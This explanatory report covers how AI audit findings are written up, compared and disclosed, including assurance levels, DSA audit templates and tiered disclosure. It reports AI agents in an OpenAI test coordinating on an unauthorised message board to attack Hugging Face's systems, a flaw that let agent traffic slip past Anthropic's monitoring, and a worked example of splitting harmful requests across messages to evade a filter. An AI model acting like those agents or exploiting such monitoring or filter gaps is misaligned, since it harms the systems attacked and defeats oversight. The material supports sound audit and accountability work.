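# Reporting and Public Disclosure of AI Audit Findings

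## What is an AI audit report, and why are audit findings not simply published?

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated questions or criteria. The auditor is an outsider with no responsibility for the system or organisation, such as a non-profit research group, a government institute, or an accounting, law or security firm. Each of the auditor's conclusions, together with the evidence for it, is called a finding, and the audit report collects these findings.

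Publications use the term "auditing" differently. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, covers outsiders who repeat a developer's tests, review its methods or try to break its safeguards, and treats "auditing" as something broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for work based on deep access to non-public information about the most capable systems. In all these cases, an outsider reaches a conclusion about someone else's system.

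An audit finding covers less than its headline may suggest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should hold only for the version, use and conditions the auditor examined. If a model both screens job applicants and drafts emails, a favourable finding about the emails is not evidence about the screening.

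An audit report also differs from a system card, in which a developer describes its own model's abilities, test results and risks. System cards often cite outside tests, as Brundage and colleagues note, but the developer chooses which results to include and how to word them. An auditor with editorial control over a report makes those choices.

A review from May 2026 illustrates the difference. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, examined a section of a risk report that the developer Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, based on evidence that emerged after the model's release, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey on how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary counted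 one missing answer as a "no".

### From fieldwork to follow-up

The stages a finding usually goes through are easiest to follow in a case where the auditors published their timeline. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a date for nearly every step. One of its central findings is that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had been in contact on an unauthorised message board joined the attack.

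Fieldwork, the collection of evidence, began on the evening of July 29. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording a single agent's run, and then about 200 more. The investigators interviewed some eight researchers and sent OpenAI a first draft on August 1. In it they warned that they could draw no confident conclusions, because they were unsure how OpenAI had put the data together and what was missing. (They could hardly have counted 700 attackers in fewer than 300 transcripts.)

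OpenAI then sent its first round of comments on the draft on August 2. The investigators revised the text that day and returned to the office on August 5 and 6. Their August 7 version measured the gap in their transcripts. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators had found the author of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then ran a larger test that put the share at roughly 30%. It also gathered about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set, and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16. They could now locate the exact action behind 93 messages in a new sample of 100, and the figure of 700 comes from a search of this fuller set. Commenting on a draft gives a company an obvious chance to pressure the auditor, but here OpenAI's comments also led to the data that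 supports the finding.

Meanwhile, OpenAI sent redactions, text or data to be removed before release, on August 12, 20 and 24. The agreement allowed it to remove anything non-public except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. The full report had quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The public version kept the number of attackers.

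METR published the final report on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own post-mortem, which the investigators had not seen beforehand. A company can respond to an audit with a separate post-mortem like this one or with a short reply printed with the audit. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an inquiry with wider aims than METR's, including finding out why OpenAI's safeguards had failed and how to prevent a repeat. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

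The engagement therefore had no follow-up, the stage at which an auditor checks whether the company has fixed the fault. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company document its repairs and that the auditor retest them and check that they have broken nothing else. Anything unresolved would stay visible in the record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for auditing research that AI systems carry out, adds a right of appeal. The audit's restrictions would stay in force until the auditors had verified the repair or an appeal had changed them.

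### Who reads the findings

Different people need a finding for different decisions.

| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Company management and board | What to repair, how soon, and whether to delay or withdraw a system |
| Regulator | Whether the company has met its duties, and whether to step in |
| Business customers | Whether to buy the system, for which tasks, and with what precautions |
| Other auditors | Whether to rely on the earlier work, repeat it or look elsewhere |
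| Courts | What the company knew, and whether it took reasonable care |
| Affected people | Whether to contest a decision or seek redress |
| The public | Whether to trust the company, and whether to press for stricter rules |

Insurers and investors face much the same question as business customers. Brundage and colleagues expect a shared audit to save these readers from each having to investigate a developer, which few have the expertise to do. Kalkar and colleagues, however, object that auditing has developed to answer developers' questions, while an organisation that uses AI wants to know how a system will perform in its own work, on its own staff and customers.

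A company can choose who reads a confidential report, but it loses that control when the report is published. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) also distinguish the people about whom a system makes decisions from the general public and from commercial competitors, and point out that each group uses the information for its own ends. Attackers are another such group.

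### Five reasons to withhold

Publishing some findings would show readers how to carry out an attack. In March 2026 a METR evaluator spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitoring missed it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite this flaw as one that an outsider without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to find. Anyone who reads about such a flaw can exploit it until the company fixes it. After the fix there is much less reason for secrecy, and this particular flaw is now public.

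Knowledge that helps someone cause harm is harder to deal with, because no repair makes it safe. An auditor who tests whether a model can assist with a biological weapon needs hard questions and correct answers. Brundage and colleagues warn that both may contain information that should not circulate widely. Developers already hold back details of how they think someone might misuse a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a full description of a safeguard can help someone get round it.

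Trade secrecy is the most contested reason for withholding findings. An auditor with good access learns how a company trains its models and what it plans to build, which would be valuable to a rival. Cofone and Strandburg, who write about algorithms that judge people such as loan applicants and job candidates, accept that disclosure can let competitors free-ride on an innovator's investment. But they also argue that companies use trade secrecy claims to hide bias, inefficiency and self-interest, so these claims should not be taken at face value. They think a company can ordinarily reveal the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices without harming innovation. Outsiders have little way to check a trade secrecy claim in a given case. For example, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the quotations in the Hugging Face report and removed some figures, and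 readers of the public version cannot tell how much the withheld material would have helped a competitor.

Audit evidence also contains a lot of personal data. Internal message channels mix safety discussions with private matters, as Charnock and colleagues observe, and employees may voice concerns in interviews that they have never raised with management. Publishing such material could expose people who did nothing wrong and make employees less frank in later interviews. Usually, the finding can still be published with names and private details removed.

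A written finding that a safeguard failed also creates legal risk, because an opponent in a lawsuit can use it as evidence that the company knew of the failure. Confidentiality between company and auditor does not always keep such a finding out of court. Charnock and colleagues note that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While audits remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing one, so the risk may deter the developers who would otherwise be most willing to be audited.

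These reasons protect different people. Secrecy about weapons knowledge and personal data mainly protects outsiders and employees, while secrecy about an unrepaired weakness can protect both users and the company. Trade secrecy and legal caution mainly serve the company, though the public also has some stake in trade secrecy, given Cofone and Strandburg's point about innovation. Nobody lists avoiding embarrassment as a good reason, but a company can easily present it as one of the others. Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept the chance that an assessor finds something improper, because an assessment that could not find anything improper would give no assurance.

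### Reasons to publish

Publication lets people compare a company's claims with an outsider's findings. Readers of Anthropic's risk report learned of the miscounted survey answer because METR could publish its review. METR expected Anthropic to amend the report, so it also wrote an updated review, but it recommended the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Someone who read only a corrected report might never learn that the first version contained an error.

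A public finding also puts pressure on the company to fix the fault. Private findings can lead to repairs too. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that British and American government testers found before release and developers then fixed. Publicity should matter most when a repair is expensive and management would rather wait. Charnock and colleagues warn that if an auditor announces only that a review took place, people may take the announcement as a sign that all is well.

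Publishing an audit finding helps other developers, who may have the same weakness and can look for it once they have read how the auditor found it. An auditor who works with several companies can pass some of these lessons between them privately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made a comparison across companies available to everyone, including developers that had not taken part.

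Readers also need to be able to check the auditor. In the Hugging Face case, METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also used in the experiments that led to the attack. The investigators also wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and none of these facts proves them wrong. Readers may still want to discount some of the numbers, which they can do only because METR published these details.

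### The least able reader sees the least

A board member who doubts a finding can ask an engineer to explain it or order a new test, and a regulator may have the power to demand the records. Members of the public can do none of these things, and they usually get the shortest version of the report. METR's work on Anthropic shows how much more reviewers can see than the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on material from an earlier review. For that earlier review, the reviewers had read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report, seen a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. This practice is honest and useful, but readers still cannot examine that evidence and must decide how far to trust METR.

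Even government auditors may not get the data they need. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithm, failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. Business customers are often in a similar position because they rarely hold the developer's records. A job applicant rejected by a screening system is in a worse position than any of them, because the applicant cannot rerun the test, probably does not know which version of the system made the decision, and may never learn that an audit took place.

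## What does an audit report contain, and can reports from different auditors be compared?

A rejected applicant who got hold of an audit of the screening system would first have to work out whether the auditor had examined the same system, and the product's name would not be enough to tell. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published the plans of a working group on comparing biological tests of AI models. The group counts the standing instructions, settings, tools and safeguards as part of the system under test, along with the model. A change to any of them may change the result, so a good report lists them all, with the dates of testing. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026.

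### What each part lets a reader judge

Brundage and colleagues list six things an audit report should contain: its scope, its assurance level (how much confidence the audit can support), its conclusions, the reasoning for each conclusion, recommendations for repair, and documentation of the evidence. The scope section should list the risks the auditor assessed and those the auditor left out, with the reason for each omission. An auditor may have skipped a risk because it did not apply, because money ran out, or because the company refused access, and only a refusal should make a reader suspicious of the company.

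A reader also needs to know which criteria the auditor used, because "low risk" could mean low by the standard of the law, industry practice or the company's own policy. Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for the most advanced AI, so two auditors may well use different ones.

Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to record each request for further information, the reason for it, and its effect on the assessment. Readers can then tell whether the auditor never looked into something or asked about it and was refused. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, commits to disclosing which configurations it could use and for how long, and to stating publicly when its access was too limited.

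Kalkar and colleagues also want auditors to separate the tests they planned in advance from those they thought of along the way. An auditor who tries fifty things and reports only the three that went wrong has found real problems but has not measured how often the system fails. Findings also need to be ranked by severity so that readers can tell minor problems, such as a late form, from serious ones, such as a disabled safeguard. For each material deficiency, Kalkar and colleagues want the report to describe the problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it, so that later readers can check the repair.

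Audit reports should treat conclusions and reasoning separately because one can be sound without the other, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Brundage and colleagues argue that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps in the reasoning and reach similar conclusions. They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of these no longer holds, for instance after a model update.

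The terms of engagement help a reader judge the auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the report summarise these terms and explain any limits they placed on access, independence or freedom to report. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template based on a survey of 28 earlier works, includes the auditor's identity among its six kinds of context. However, a reader cannot tell from the names on a report who controlled the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents by several governments' AI safety institutes in 2025. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Kenyan researchers built new tasks, translated test data and co-authored the report, but no document shows Kenya running a model.

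Brundage and colleagues would also include the company's response where appropriate, with its objections and the auditor's answers, so that readers can see what the company does and does not dispute.

### When the auditor cannot tell

Kalkar and colleagues want reports to distinguish what passed, what failed and what the auditor could not assess for lack of information. They treat a well-supported finding of "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. An auditor who can only pass or fail a system may well pass it after finding nothing wrong in sparse records, so the company benefits from keeping its records sparse. Allowing a finding of insufficient evidence removes most of that benefit.

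The option of finding "insufficient evidence" does not remove all of the incentive to withhold information, because a company that expects to fail would still prefer that finding. The auditor therefore also has to state whether the information does not exist, the company could not release it, or the company would not release it. Kalkar and colleagues also propose an arbitration authority that would make binding decisions on whether the company must comply with a request. Without something like that, the auditor can only record a refusal.

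### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on time and access. Brundage and colleagues express this in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical engagement | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly sending the system inputs and reading its outputs | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
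| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the system's internals | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Computing records show no hidden training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
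| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, several separate teams and unannounced inspections | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027.

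A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, not how well the company did, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A hurried reader can also easily miss a change in the wording of the examples. At AAL-1 the auditor has found no sign of a problem, while at AAL-2 the auditor confirms that something is true. Accountants make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

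Audits do not always fit the scale. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack took only four weeks, which would put it at AAL-1. But it examined one narrow question, and the investigators' access to internal transcripts and staff was closer to that of an AAL-2 audit. The level would describe this work poorly unless the scope were stated with it.

### What the existing formats standardise

The most widely used of the new templates comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the result. These audits test compliance with legal duties and are not specifically about AI, but they cover the recommender systems that choose what users see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains a template for the audit report and another for the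 company's account of how it has carried out the auditor's recommendations. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor can also decline to give an opinion. Accountants call this a disclaimer, and it resembles Kalkar and colleagues' "insufficient evidence".

The template has made the reports similar in structure. KPMG, itself an audit firm, found in its *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2025) that they were generally consistent, with test procedures and a conclusion for each article of the law. But the overall opinions barely distinguish one platform from another. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, which ended in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with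 comments, and only Stripchat received a fully positive one.

"Negative" can describe a range of results, too. In the Play store audit report that Google (2025) published, the label "negative – except for" applies to duties that Google had met only in part, whether or not it had since fixed the problem. The conclusions on single duties are more informative than the overall opinion, but they are hard to compare because the template does not define compliance. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, auditors apply the benchmarks that the platform's own management uses, and may comment on them but not substitute their own.

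DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms assessed one duty, which is to let users declare that a post is commercial. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour, and all eight platforms passed. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, concludes that the effectiveness of the first audits depended on which firm did the work and how it defined the key terms. The reports do include some of the benchmarks, which DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts among their few useful disclosures.

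Accountants have an older standard for work outside financial statements, ISAE 3000, last revised in 2013. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, recommends it in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* for AI systems, which do not fit a traditional financial audit. The standard separates five roles, including the party responsible for the system, whoever measures it against the criteria, and whoever commissions the work. One company may hold several of these roles, and readers should know when it does. ISAE 3000 provides a structure but no tests for AI, and the level of assurance an auditor can offer depends on having agreed criteria. For this reason, Forvis Mazars, another audit firm, recommended only limited assurance for the first audits under the Digital Services Act, rising to reasonable assurance a year later, once platforms and auditors shared an understanding of the criteria.

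AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets conditions for evaluators' work. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs at least the freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, enough time and computing power, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has assessed OpenAI's models before release, says it follows the standard in every assessment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that AEF-1 does not require access to a developer's code, development process or staff. The standard also leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator, so two evaluators can both meet it while running entirely different tests.

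*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed reporting format and also the narrowest, covering only benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. It sets out 28 criteria, some of them alternatives to each other, which include the number of questions, the exact model version, the scoring method and the scores of human experts. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an independent body can see it and vouch for it. Version 1 covers only the quality of the reporting, so a weak test would meet the criteria if it were fully described.

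*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote about their own models in spring 2025. Of 23 criteria, 16 were each at least partly met by at least one report, and no report met any of the other seven. For instance, none of the developers gave an example question or stated concretely what result would have proved their conclusions wrong.

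Reed and colleagues also found a case in which the format of a test changed its apparent result, which shows that two scores on a test of the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on troubleshooting in virology, using questions with one correct answer each, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The first pair of scores showed no progress between the models, possibly because the easier version had reached its ceiling. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report.

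The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, gives outside evaluators a partial rule for comparing models in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Scoring should always be the same. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may show little of what another can do. Evaluators should then record each change to the test, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

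### The same formula with different answers

Audit reports that use identical scoring still aren't comparable if the auditors group their data differently. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and these audits use the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio of 1.00 means that the group is selected at the same rate as the most-selected group.

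| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 64 of 120 (53%) | 32 of 120 (27%) | 0.50 |

Two auditors can reach different results from the same data without either making a mistake. Suppose one employer accepts 60% of its applicants and another accepts 20%, and most of the men applied to the first and most of the women to the second. An auditor who examines each employer separately finds equal acceptance rates for men and women at both, while an auditor who pools the data finds that women succeed half as often as men.

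Pooling can also hide a difference. Suppose employer C selects 18 of 20 men and 54 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60, and employer D selects 40 of 100 men and 4 of 20 women, a ratio of 0.50. Together they select 58 of 120 men and 58 of 120 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.00. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The right figure depends on the question. A woman applying to employer C needs C's own ratio, while someone studying how women fare across all users of the tool needs the pooled figure and the reasons for it. A template with a single box for "impact ratio" would present 1.00 and 0.50 as comparable, even though they measure different things. If the auditor printed the counts for each employer, a reader could calculate both. The counts would also show that a small change in selections could shift some ratios noticeably. If employer A had selected 11 women instead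 of 12, its ratio would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.92.

### Are templates worth having?

The clearest benefit of reporting checklists is that they show what a report leaves out. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models, but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues noticed this while working through the STREAM checklist, and added experts' scores from other publications. The model had outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of that test. Without a checklist, a reader could easily have overlooked the missing human scores.

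The usual objection to standards is that they encourage box-ticking. Kalkar and colleagues fear that a lucrative audit market will reduce the work to streamlined checklists with little scientific rigour, and Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will work towards whatever a standard measures. STREAM's own limits show that the danger is real. Still, an expert can recognise a worthless test from a full description, but not if the auditor leaves the description out. Readers without that expertise depend on somebody else to check the work, and both papers propose an oversight body that would inspect audits.

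Others object that the methods are too new to standardise. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*, a plan by the US standards institute for a general standard on testing AI, avoids prescribing particular methods because they are changing so fast. Participants in a discussion written up by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be. The objection is a good argument against standardising tests but a much weaker one against standardising what auditors must disclose, because the model version, the dates, the refused requests and the source of funding will matter whichever tests are used. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements on methods as those methods are shown to work. Until then, auditors should disclose when no reliable method exists for a question they have been asked to answer.

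One drawback of giving auditors wide discretion is that a company can look for a lenient one. In its first audit under the Digital Services Act, the social network X received relatively critical opinions from FTI Consulting, some of them on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, recounts that X then hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working towards FTI's recommendations. The shared template did not prevent this. It would also be hard to tell how much of any difference between the two firms' opinions reflects a change at X and how much reflects the change of auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring the auditor's effect directly, by giving different auditors the same evidence and seeing whether they reach similar conclusions.

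## Who should see which version of the report?

To repeat an audit, another auditor needs the full report and its evidence. But sending the full report to everyone who might want to check it would also expose it to competitors and attackers. The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, which gives some readers a more detailed version than others. Cofone and Strandburg break the problem into choices about what to disclose, when, to whom and on what legal grounds.

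For each reader, the designer of the tiers has to ask how much detail the reader needs to make a decision, how much harm a leak would do, and what would prevent one. Sometimes the most useful detail is also the most dangerous. An engineer repairing a safety filter needs the exact wording of the requests that got past it, which an attacker could also use. But a company choosing between two products mainly needs to know how often each filter fails in work like its own, and that figure is much less useful to an attacker. Similarly, Cofone and Strandburg think a company can publish the false positive and false negative rates of a system that judges people, and how its decisions are distributed across social groups, without helping applicants cheat or rivals copy the system.

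Some ways of sharing a report protect confidential information better than others. Publication is irreversible. A confidentiality agreement lets the reader keep a copy, and any penalty comes only after a leak. On-site reading is stricter, because the reader works in the company's offices, often on its devices, and takes no copy away. Charnock and colleagues think that limits on copying could make developers willing to give more access on site. They also warn that a company with too much control over an auditor's notes could undermine the auditor's independence. Courts can issue protective orders that let only the other side's lawyers or experts see a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that unions or public interest organisations could similarly read confidential material on other people's behalf.

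### Three proposals

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get a standardised summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The company could publish its own summary, but the auditor would attest that it was fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator would decide, or a standard-setting body once one existed.

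Kalkar and colleagues propose five tiers:

- **Full findings** go to the audited company and to a body that licenses and oversees auditors. A regulator or court also gets them where the company needs to correct something.
- **Case-specific findings** go to whoever is settling a dispute, and cover only that dispute.
- **Deployment- and use-relevant findings** tell a developer, or a business using its model, about its own system and responsibilities, without the other's secrets. Insurers and buyers would get findings on the same terms.
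- **Anonymous, aggregate insights** combine many audits for standard-setters, policymakers and bodies that certify auditors or test their methods. They also feed into public reporting.
- **A public assurance statement** gives the limits of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations.

The body that pays the auditors would get no findings at all, since knowing the results might compromise its impartiality.

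Charnock and colleagues focus on the public version and assume that the relevant staff at the developer see the full findings first. They describe four degrees of disclosure. Disclosing nothing best protects the company's secrets and reputation, and may make developers more willing to host a review, but it puts no public pressure on them to fix problems. Disclosing only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, adds a little transparency at little risk, but gives readers no way to judge what the auditors found.

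A summary report adds the main findings, the access the auditors had, the limitations and the recommendations. It takes less work to prepare than a detailed report, but readers cannot examine the evidence, and the two sides may argue over what to include. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that someone may want to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. A detailed report adds the methods, evidence and unanswered questions, so readers can tell a firm conclusion from a tentative one, and other developers can learn from it. But it takes longer to vet, exposes more sensitive information if the vetting fails, and may put off developers who would have accepted a summary. Charnock and colleagues still recommend a detailed public report at least every three months.

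| Reader | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Full report | Full report and record | Full private findings |
| Regulator | Full or lightly redacted report | Full report and record where the company must correct something | Public report, with a fuller one in serious cases |
| Business customer | Public summary | Findings about its own use | Public report |
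| Other auditors | Public summary, unless someone gives them the full report | Material for a dispute they are reviewing, otherwise the public statement | Public report |
| Public | Scope, assurance level and conclusions | Overall result and limitations, plus trends across audits | Detailed report |

The main disagreement is over whether the public should trust the auditor or be able to check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues want something like financial auditing, where experts read confidential records and outsiders rely on their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would have the auditors checked by an oversight body, which would need the full record to do so. Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to be able to examine the evidence themselves. Relying on an overseer is reasonable if the overseer is good, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their scheme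 do not yet exist or have no mandate to oversee AI audits. Until those bodies exist and have that mandate, the public needs more detail than it will afterward.

Developers' own reports raise the same problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a high-level public report on the models a company uses internally, and fuller private reports for evaluators or regulators. It does not specify exactly which items belong in which report. Laws that already set up public and private tiers differ on what goes in each.

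### One finding, five readers

Suppose an auditor sends 500 harmful requests to a chatbot, and its safety filter misses 60 of them (12%). Of the 500 requests, 400 are plainly worded, and the filter misses 20 of these (5%). Each of the other 100 is split across several messages so that no single message looks harmful, and the filter misses 40 of these (40%). The auditor also sends 1,000 harmless requests, and the filter wrongly blocks 30 (3%). These numbers are invented. Under tiers like those of Kalkar and colleagues, the readers might see the following.

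| Reader | What the reader sees | What the reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All the results, the conversations in which the filter failed, and what would show that a repair works | Any test requests the auditor keeps back for a retest |
| Regulator | The same report and record | Whether the filter now in use behaves like the one the auditor tested, unless the regulator tests it too |
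| Business customer | The filter missed 40% of harmful requests spread over several messages, so long conversations need a second check | Whether the test requests resemble those of its own users |
| Other auditors | Across many audits, filters do worse on requests spread over several messages | Which companies this applies to, and how each auditor ran the test |
| Public | The filter's version, the test dates, an overall result of "partly effective" and the main limitations | How the auditor chose and counted the requests, and what "partly" means |

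The auditor may withhold some material even from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues would give the developer the full record, but Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without the auditor's consent. A developer that saw the 500 test requests could train the filter to catch those and little else. The auditor could share the 60 failures and write new requests for the retest, but the developer would have to trust that the new requests were as fair as the originals.

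The public statement might not include the 12% at all. If it did, readers would still be missing a lot. They could not tell whether the filter had missed 60 requests out of 500 or 3 out of 25. If the requests were a random sample, 60 out of 500 would suggest a true rate of roughly 9% to 15%, while 3 out of 25 would fit anything from about 4% to 30%. The figure also depends on the auditor's choice of requests. With 250 of each kind and the same two failure rates, the filter would have missed 22.5%. And a developer can always lower the miss rate by making the filter block more, so readers need the 3% as well. (A filter that blocked everything would miss nothing.)

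A real audit can be misleading in the same way. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes cases in which a published rate supported one conclusion while another figure the auditors had already calculated supported the opposite one. It proposes nine items that every fairness audit should report to prevent such misreadings. It also notes that regulators and procurement reviewers work from the report rather than the code behind it, so they don't see figures the report omits.

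In the invented case, most of this information would be safe to publish. The counts of 60 out of 500 and 30 out of 1,000 would give an attacker almost no help. The 40% figure is more sensitive because it suggests a method of attack, so the auditor could withhold it until the developer had repaired the filter. The auditor could keep the wording of the successful requests confidential for longer. Sorting a report item by item takes more work than labelling the whole document "confidential", but it would give the public a usable finding.

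### Does tiering work?

A regulator may receive a full report but have nobody who can understand it. Cofone and Strandburg point out that judging an AI system can take expertise in both data science and the field where the system is used. They suggest phased disclosure, in which a company first provides basic information and must give more detail only if the basic information suggests a problem. This would give a small agency less to read. An agency could also bring in outside help. Kalkar and colleagues propose expert panels for contested findings, modelled on the UK Financial Conduct Authority's power to order an independent review of a firm at the firm's expense.

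Neither idea helps much if nobody at the agency notices the problem. After an accident, an unread report could still show what the auditor had told the company, but by then the harm has happened. So a staff shortage at the agency is a reason to publish more, because outside researchers can then spot problems the agency has missed.

Tiers can also shelter a company from criticism. A company that would never admit to hiding a bad result may be comfortable putting it in a confidential tier. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies report on AI risk, found that most publicly acknowledge no such risks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a silent company manages its risks well or does not manage them at all. Companies that do report gain little credit and may attract criticism, which gives them a reason to prefer the confidential tiers.

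There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This seems a good reason to publish methods and reasoning, which improve when other researchers can criticise them. It is a weaker reason to publish the wording of a successful attack, since researchers can usually discuss a test's design without it. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies will refuse access if their information gets too little protection and can suppress findings if it gets too much, and that there is no tested consensus on the right amount.

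Every extra copy also adds to the risk of a leak, because a reader may be careless or dishonest, or a court may order someone to hand the copy over. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may hesitate to share incident reports and board minutes for this reason. Security rules can reduce the risk. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check auditors' security before they get access, that regulators and courts meet the same standards, and that auditors who mishandle information can lose their licence. The damage from a leak depends more on what the copies contain than on how many there are. One leaked copy of the successful requests could do far more harm than a thousand copies of the 12% figure, so good tiers limit dangerous material to very few readers and let the rest circulate.

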